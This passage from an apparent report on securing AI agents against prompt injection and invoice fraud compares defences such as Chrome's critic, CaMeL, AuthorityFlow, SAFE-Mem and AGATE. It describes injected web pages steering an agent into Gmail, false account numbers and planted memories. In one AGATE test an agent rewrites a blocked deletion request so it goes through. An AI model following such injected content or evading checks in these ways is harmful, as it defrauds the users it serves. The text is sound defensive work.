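Google's design for Chrome is more flexible. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a separate component that decides which origins are relevant to each task. The agent can read all of these origins, but can click and type on only some of them. If a user asked it to copy prices from Northfield's site into the company's ordering system, the agent would need to read the first and write to the second. The component never receives text from the pages, so a hostile page can't directly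 cause it to add a site. When Parker wrote, Google had released only a simpler version that tracked the sites where the agent could both read and write.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks every action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the user's request. In the Comet attack, the user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, so a working critic should have stopped the agent from opening Gmail.

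The critic would be less useful against a false invoice, because if the user has asked the agent to pay Northfield, a payment to the fraudster's account looks like part of the task. That leaves the user to catch the fraud when Chrome asks for permission, which it should do before a purchase, a payment or a message. Chrome also asks before the agent visits a banking or medical site on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. Another model scans each page for injections and can stop the agent from acting on them.

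Chrome thus uses a site's identity mainly to keep it separate from other sites, and selects sites by relevance to the task rather than reputation. This part of the design doesn't penalise honest newcomers, because a bakery's three-week-old website can be as relevant as Google's.

OpenAI uses a different test to prevent leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can carry private data to the site it belongs to. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT opens an address that OpenAI's web crawler has already found, but treats an address it has just composed itself as unsafe. An address such as john.wikipedia.org should fail this test unless the crawler has already found it. Chrome has a similar check.

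Gend's *AI agent link safety* says OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because those sites can redirect visitors or display other people's content. Yet in an October 2025 statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's security chief advised people to let its browser agent use their signed-in accounts only for well-defined tasks on "very trusted sites". This advice reduces the risk, but people would probably have counted Reddit and Gmail as very trusted, and both display other people's content.

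### Authenticate the sender, or trust nobody?

Archebelle-Smith (2026), writing for the mail provider Fastmail in *The future of email*, argues that authentication should stop forgeries before they reach the mailbox, because an assistant looking for tasks may act on an urgent message without noticing the extra letter in a domain or the odd request that a careful person might catch. Archebelle-Smith expects authentication to develop as HTTPS did, from good practice into something people notice only when it is missing.

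That comparison also shows the argument's limits, because phishing sites adopted HTTPS too, and a certificate now does almost nothing to distinguish them from honest sites. If nearly every sender authenticates their mail, failing authentication will be a stronger warning than it is today, but passing will be even weaker evidence of honesty. Archebelle-Smith accepts that authentication "confirms domain identity, not intent" and that a scammer with a lookalike domain can pass.

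The other position is to treat all incoming content as untrusted, whoever sent it. Poehnelt, who used to work on Google Workspace, argues in *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor* that developers who connect a model to an inbox unintentionally treat the inbox as trusted. Poehnelt recommends filtering email before it reaches the model. Microsoft (2025) adds limits on the damage, such as asking for the user's consent and blocking known ways of leaking data. Nylas advises customers to cap how many emails an agent can send, for example at 50 an hour, and to restrict whom it can write to, since most internal agents need fewer than 20 addresses. These limits apply equally to emails from a stranger and from Northfield's real account.

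The two positions overlap. Both accept that a verified sender can send hostile text. AgentMail's *Security* tells customers that even with screening, their own software must decide what the agent may do. The second position also depends on identity, because Chrome must know where content came from to separate two sites, and Copilot must know this to exclude outside mail.

They differ on how much a pass should count. It is sensible for the invoice agent to combine them by using a pass to find Northfield's record but letting no email change the bank account, even one that passes. Treating all mail as untrusted is reasonable if it means limiting what the mail can make the agent do, but an agent that can't read mail at all can't process emailed invoices.

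### Missing error rates

AgentMail, Superagent and Google don't give error rates in their descriptions of these defences. Google measures how often its simulated attacks on Chrome succeed and uses the results to guide its engineers, but Parker doesn't report the success rate. Google also offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who show they can break through Chrome's security boundaries.

Microsoft publishes more, though not the numbers an agent's developer needs. In a comparison it ran itself, covering February to April 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that Defender missed 59% fewer serious email threats than the next-best rival email gateway. The comparison includes no separate result for prompt injections and no false-positive rate. Microsoft also highlights how much malicious mail Defender removes after delivery. That protects an employee who opens the email hours later, but it may be too late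 for an agent that reads it within seconds.

Touil reported almost 10,000 injections, but a count of detections doesn't show how many were mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose one email in 100,000 contains an injection, and a filter quarantines 99% of these but also quarantines only one honest email in 10,000. Among a million emails, it would quarantine about 10 injections and about 100 honest messages, so most of the quarantined mail would be honest.

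A company can measure some of this itself. It can send its own agent harmless test injections and count how many get through. It can also count the legitimate emails in Defender's quarantine. It can't inspect the emails that AgentMail drops, but it could look for orders with no invoice and ask the suppliers whether they sent one.

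## What authority can a verified source be given?

A company that sets up an invoice agent has to decide what the agent may do without asking anyone. A provenance signal can show that fraud is unlikely, but the decision also depends on how much a mistake would cost.

### The cost of a wrong payment

If the agent pays without asking, its expected loss is the chance of fraud multiplied by the amount. If it asks first, it uses some of a person's time. It should therefore pay without asking only when this holds:

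```
chance of fraud × loss if it is fraud  <  cost of asking
```

The idea is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks.

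The average email fraud attempt that Cloudflare recorded in 2025 was for $49,225, and the median was almost the same. Cloudflare thinks fraudsters choose amounts that are worth stealing but small enough to avoid the strictest approval rules. If asking costs $5 (ten minutes of work at $30 an hour), paying without asking makes sense only when the chance of fraud is below 5/49,225, or about 1 in 10,000. For Northfield's smaller invoice of $18,400, the limit is 1 in 3,680.

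The signals don't come close to that. The table uses the invented example of 40 requests to change a bank account, 10 of them fraudulent:

| What the agent knows about the request | Chance of fraud | Expected loss on $18,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 25% | $4,600 |
| The email passed DMARC | 22% | $4,000 |
| It passed, and the domain is on file | 7% | $1,300 |
| It also has no unfamiliar file-sharing link | 3% | $550 |
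| Most the agent should accept without asking | 0.027% | $5 |

To get from 7% to the limit, the agent would need new evidence that is about 270 times as likely to accompany an honest request as a fraudulent one. Checking the email itself is unlikely to provide that evidence, because a thief with access to Northfield's mailbox can produce nearly everything an honest bookkeeper can.

The calculation treats the whole payment as lost, though banks can sometimes stop a transfer. Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that an FBI team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts. If the company expected to recover that share, the limit for the average attempt would rise to about 1 in 4,100. But Cloudflare counted attempts, and successful frauds may be larger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email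 compromise with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 each. A loss of that size would lower the limit to 1 in 24,600. Asking may also cost more than $5 if it delays a payment.

These corrections matter little when the chance of fraud is 7%, or about 1 in 14. For the smallest attempt in Cloudflare's data, $450, asking would be worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 90. At 7%, asking is worthwhile for any payment above about $70.

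A fake Northfield invoice does less harm if the agent pays it into the account on file, because the money goes to the real Northfield, which can return it. If sorting that out costs $50 in staff time, the agent can pay without asking as long as the chance of a mistake is below 10%. The company can therefore let the agent pay routine invoices on its own while still requiring it to ask about every new account.

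### A plan the email can't change

The company could put that rule in the agent's instructions, but models follow such rules unevenly, as the experiments with labels showed. Several research designs instead enforce limits in software around the model.

An influential early one is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts:

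1. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan. It doesn't read any outside content.
2. Another model reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the plan needs. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the company's policy before every tool call.

If the finance manager asks the agent to pay Northfield's invoice, a hidden instruction in the invoice email can't make the agent also forward the mailbox to a stranger. The email could still supply a false account number, so the company also needs a policy on which values may come from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this approach with an ordinary sandbox, which might either allow all outgoing mail or forbid it. If the sandbox allows mail, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible email.

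CaMeL is safe partly because it is rigid. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in one benchmark, and proposes learning an agent's normal behaviour from its past runs instead. When the paper's system checks the values in a tool call, it distinguishes trusted sources, such as the user's contacts, from untrusted ones, such as incoming email. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

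### Which source may supply which fact

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which the agent performs the task its user requested, but with a detail the attacker supplied. In one example, a bank transfer goes to the attacker's account even though the protected record of the payee is unchanged. The attacker only has to put a false account number where the agent will read it, and doesn't need a hidden command.

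Their defence, AuthorityFlow, has three stages:

1. It uses the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the type of each source to decide which source may supply which fact. It fixes these permissions before it examines any value the agent proposes, so a false value can't change them. If an email claims to be an official record, AuthorityFlow ignores the claim.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow traces each important value back to the text it came from, including any facts in between.
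3. It accepts the value only if that text supports it and the source had permission to supply it. Otherwise it stops the call.

For Northfield's invoice, the permissions might be:

| Fact | Source that may supply it |
|---|---|
| Which supplier to pay | The finance manager's request |
| Invoice number and amount | The invoice, if it matches an order |
| Bank account | The supplier file |

The email supports the new account number but has no permission to supply it. The supplier file has permission, but its entry for Northfield Packaging, a different company, wouldn't support a payment to Northfield Paper. Both tests in the last stage matter, since attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time when the researchers removed the permission test and 28.5% when they removed the support test.

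Wang and colleagues compared several defences on 144 pairs of tasks, each with an attacked version and a clean one. These are some of the results for an agent using the model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |

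AuthorityFlow preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL did, but it let through 13 attacks, compared with one for CaMeL. When it stopped an attack, the user's task often failed too. Adding a step that proposes a replacement value and checks it in the same way raised the share of attacked tasks the agent completed from 27% to 58%. For Northfield, the replacement would be the account on file.

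AuthorityFlow also relies on a language model for its checks. When the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B as the checker, 24% of attacks succeeded.

Even a 9% failure rate is too high for payments. If a quarter of requests to change an account were attacks like these, the agent would pay the fraudster on about 2% of these requests, an expected loss of roughly $415 per request on an $18,400 invoice. To bring this below $5, a defence would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 920 attacks, and 144 tests are too few to establish that. For a field as important as the account number, ordinary code should require an exact match with the supplier file. AuthorityFlow is more useful for the many other details that a developer can't write a rule for in advance.

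### Memories keep their source's rank

Hu's tests showed that stored notes often lose the warning that a claim is unverified, so an agent might later treat Northfield's claim to have a new account as fact.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, designed a memory that prevents this. It ranks claims in five kinds, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Kind | A Northfield example |
|---|---|
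| Description | An email says Northfield has a new account |
| Attribute | Northfield has a new account |
| Preference | We like to pay Northfield early |
| Rule | Always pay Northfield within 30 days |
| Permission | The agent may pay Northfield up to $20,000 |

SAFE-Mem also records the highest kind that each source can establish. The principal's own words can establish any of them. Emails, web pages and documents can establish only descriptions. The memory then counts at the lower of the two levels:

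```
level of a memory = the lower of  (the kind of claim it makes,
                                   the highest kind its source can establish)
```

If an email says "the agent may pay this account", SAFE-Mem stores the statement as a description. The agent can repeat it when somebody asks what the email said. But SAFE-Mem refuses a tool call that uses the account number if the number appears only in such descriptions and not in the user's request.

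Repeating a claim doesn't help an attacker against SAFE-Mem, because each copy is still only a description. Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for agreement among memories. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on A-MemGuard succeeded 36% of the time when the attacker planted three paraphrased copies of a claim and 68% of the time with five. Against SAFE-Mem, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 7.5%.

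In the main test, SAFE-Mem reduced the attack success rate from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini and from 26.7% to 2.6% with the newer GPT-5.6-terra. With the newer model, a defence that withheld everything derived from outside content did about as well, at 2.7%. But it correctly recalled only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked the agent to remember, compared with 86.3% for SAFE-Mem. Users often ask an agent to remember something while it is handling outside content, so the stricter defence withheld those requests too.

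SAFE-Mem doesn't distinguish between Northfield and a fraudster, because emails from both arrive through the same channel. This limits the damage from a stolen mailbox, but the agent can't use SAFE-Mem to determine whose account number is right. The principal can also raise a claim's authority by mistake. If the finance manager tells the agent to remember the bank details in a fraudulent email, SAFE-Mem gives those details the manager's authority.

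### Permission for one exact action

AGATE, from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, asks who authorized an action and where its data came from. It makes both decisions in ordinary code, without a language model. The company sets its permissions outside the agent's conversation. For routine Northfield invoices, one might look like this:

```
tool      pay_supplier
target    Northfield's account on file
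amount    at most $20,000 per payment, $250,000 in total
uses      15
expires   2027-12-31
```

When an action needs a person's approval, AGATE ties the approval to the exact details of the request. If the finance manager approves a payment of $18,400 to the old account and the agent then tries to pay the new one, the approval doesn't apply. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. A company should reduce the limit to one use for payments, although AGATE also asks for approval again when it recognises a repeated action.

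Text can never create a permission. In one test, an agent needed standing authorization to issue two refunds, and an attacker had written a false authorization into its memory file. AGATE refused the refund because no tools had been approved in advance. But if the company had given the agent general permission to use the refund tool, this check would have let the request through, and AGATE would have had to rely on its check of where the data came from.

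That check is weaker, because it works by recognising copied text. In another test, on a simulated mailbox, an attacker wanted the agent to delete emails permanently. AGATE blocked the first attempt, but the agent rewrote the details of the request and the deletion went through. The check also refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five involved legitimate reuse of text and two involved files that AGATE had confused because of their names.

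An invoice agent routinely copies invoice numbers and amounts from emails into payments, so it would probably cause many such refusals. Checking the account number against the supplier file avoids the problem, because the check doesn't depend on how the agent worded the request. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks AGATE prevents overall, so its results can't be compared with those of AuthorityFlow or SAFE-Mem.

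### Should outside content ever have authority?

Under these designs, no email can direct the agent to do anything, so checking who sent it might seem unnecessary. This strict approach is attractive because attackers can steal or buy every good provenance signal, and doing so can't defeat a rule that ignores the sender.

Northfield has no more authority than a stranger to tell the agent to forward mail, and a DMARC pass doesn't change that. But authority also includes supplying facts, and the agent needs some from outside, such as how much Northfield is charging, the invoice number, and eventually which bank account Northfield uses. An agent that obeys only the finance manager can still put the wrong account number into a payment the manager requested. Spotlighting is meant to stop models from following outside instructions, but more than two thirds of the attacks on Wang and colleagues'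 agent succeeded with it in place.

A defender of the strict view could reply that the agent should take bank details only from the supplier file. That is a good rule, but it moves the problem of provenance from the agent to the person who maintains the file. That person has to decide which requests to believe when entering a supplier's details or updating them after the supplier changes banks.

Giving every source a fixed level of trust, whatever the task, also makes an agent less useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of AuthorityFlow that adapts permissions to the task, the agent completed 59.7% of clean tasks instead of 82.6%, while successful attacks fell only from 9.0% to 7.6%. An agent should be able to take the amount from an invoice, for example, even if it isn't allowed to take the account number from it.

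The agent also needs provenance to find the right supplier's record, as in the DMARC calculation.

### What the agent may do with Northfield's email

The company can turn this into a policy. Here is one for an email that asks the agent to pay Northfield's invoice into a new account:

| Source of the email | May read | May believe | May do alone | May do after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified: names Northfield's domain but has no DMARC pass | Visible text | That an email makes this claim | Hold the email and tell the manager | Contact Northfield using the details on file |
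| Verified stranger: passes for northfieldpapers.example | Visible text | That the owner of this other domain authorized the email | Hold it, look up the domain and tell the manager | Start the checks for a new supplier |
| Verified known supplier: passes for the domain on file | Visible text, the PDF and the linked letter | That Northfield's domain authorized the email, and routine details such as the invoice number | Match the invoice to an order and hold the payment | Arrange a call to the number on file |
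| Known supplier, confirmed by phone | The same | That Northfield has a new account | Pay this invoice into it, within the manager's limit | Save the account for future payments |

Reading has its own column because an email can contain an injection. In every row, ordinary code should remove hidden text before a model reads the email, and that model shouldn't have access to the payment tool.

The third row covers a request to change accounts. If the same verified email contained only a routine invoice, the agent could pay the invoice to the account on file under the $20,000 permission. What the agent may do for the same sender therefore depends on what the email asks for.

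The phone call counts as a second channel only if it doesn't depend on the email, so the number must have been in the company's records before the request arrived. A reply from Northfield's address isn't enough, because a thief with access to the mailbox can write one, and the linked letter may come from the same thief. The finance manager's approval gives the agent authority to pay but no new evidence about who owns the account, so it isn't a second channel either.

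Suppose a call exposes 99% of frauds and honest suppliers always confirm. A confirmation then lowers the chance of fraud from 7% to about 0.07%, and the expected loss on the invoice to about $14. Another $5 check would be worthwhile only if it caught more than 37% of the remaining frauds. A manager who just clicks "approve" is unlikely to catch that many, but checking with the bank that the account is in Northfield's name might.

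Saving the new account needs a separate approval because a false entry in the supplier file would send each monthly payment to the wrong account. At $18,400 a month, that could total about $221,000 in a year.

### Lowering and raising authority

The table sets a maximum for each row. The agent may do less if something looks wrong, but an additional good signal doesn't let it do more than the company has allowed:

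```
authority of an email = the lower of  (what the evidence supports,

what the principal allows this sender)
```

If Northfield's email passes DMARC but its domain is on a phishing blocklist, the agent should treat the email as unverified. If the email comes with a content credential, a verified logo and a link to a site with an EV certificate, it stays in the third row. Those signals may make the agent more confident that Northfield is involved, but the company has decided that nobody can change a bank account by email.

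The agent should treat bad and good signals differently in this way because the mistakes have unequal costs. Doubting an honest email because of a bad signal leads to a question that costs $5, but if the agent trusts a fraudulent email because of a good signal, the company may lose $18,400, or 3,680 times as much.

Attackers sometimes want checks to fail, though. Somebody who wanted to disrupt Northfield's business could send the agent's company dozens of emails that pretend to be from Northfield and fail DMARC. If each failure lowered the agent's trust in Northfield, the agent might stop paying its genuine invoices. A failure should therefore lower the authority of that email without affecting the supplier's record.

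An agent should treat a warning in the text of an email with even more care. If a sender writes that Northfield's old account is frozen because of fraud and the agent cancels a payment in response, the sender has directed the agent's action. Fake compliance holds stopped legitimate work in this way in Xiao's experiments. The agent can pause and ask about the warning, but the sender shouldn't be able to cancel the payment.

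The principal can raise a limit, but not by ordinary email, because an attacker who forges a message from the finance manager could raise the limit and then send the invoice. The company should keep these limits in a settings page or file that the agent can't edit, as AGATE does.

### Asking instead of blocking

Lowering authority freely is reasonable only if an honest sender's email then prompts a question instead of being lost. In the first DMARC estimate, 1,100 of 10,000 emails didn't pass, and 932 of those were honest. If the company discarded all 1,100, it would lose those 932, while asking about all of them at $5 each would cost $5,500. Asking is therefore cheaper if the average honest email is worth more than about $6.

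Many emails aren't worth $6 to a company, so the agent shouldn't ask about every newsletter that fails DMARC. It can just file most of them and ask only when an action depends on the email. Asking about all 40 requests to change an account would cost $200 a year. Three of the honest suppliers in that example had moved to a new domain or had their mail forwarded. If the agent asked about them, each would wait a day or two for a phone call, whereas if it blocked them, they might wait weeks without knowing why.

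A bakery that opened three weeks ago also benefits. The agent may ask about its first order because its domain is new, but once somebody has approved the bakery as a supplier, the agent can check routine invoices against that record instead of asking about them.

When the agent asks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a method that calculates when an agent should pause during a long task. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and participants finished 13.5% faster on average. The agents' mistakes in that study were accidental, and people could repair them. A payment may be impossible to reverse, so the invoice agent has to ask before it pays, whatever else it asks about.

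### When people stop checking

If the agent asked about all 10,000 emails, the finance manager would face about 40 questions every working day, and the correct answer would almost always be yes. People don't stay careful under those conditions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

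*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were inspecting the code less. The study can't fully separate this explanation from the possibility that they had learned the code was good.

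Some users stop reviewing their agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of these users had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Asking the finance manager helps less if the answers are careless. If the manager approves half of the frauds without noticing, asking about a request with a 7% chance of fraud still leaves an expected loss of about $640 on Northfield's invoice. Asking is still better than paying automatically, but the company can no longer treat an approval as proof that somebody checked.

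The most reliable remedy is to limit what the agent can do so that it needs to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running its coding agent, Claude Code, in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. If the sandbox is set up correctly, the agent can work freely inside it because its mistakes can't spread. Letting the invoice agent pay routine invoices into accounts on file similarly reduces how often it has to ask.

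The remaining questions should give the manager the information needed to answer them. For Northfield, ordinary code could show the old and new account numbers, the verified domain, the phone number on file and a warning that the company may not be able to recover the payment. The model shouldn't write this summary, because an injection could make it describe a new account as already confirmed. A defense such as Agent-Sentry wouldn't stop that, since it checks only tool calls. The screen could also require the manager to enter the name of the person at Northfield who confirmed the account, which is harder to do by habit than clicking "approve".
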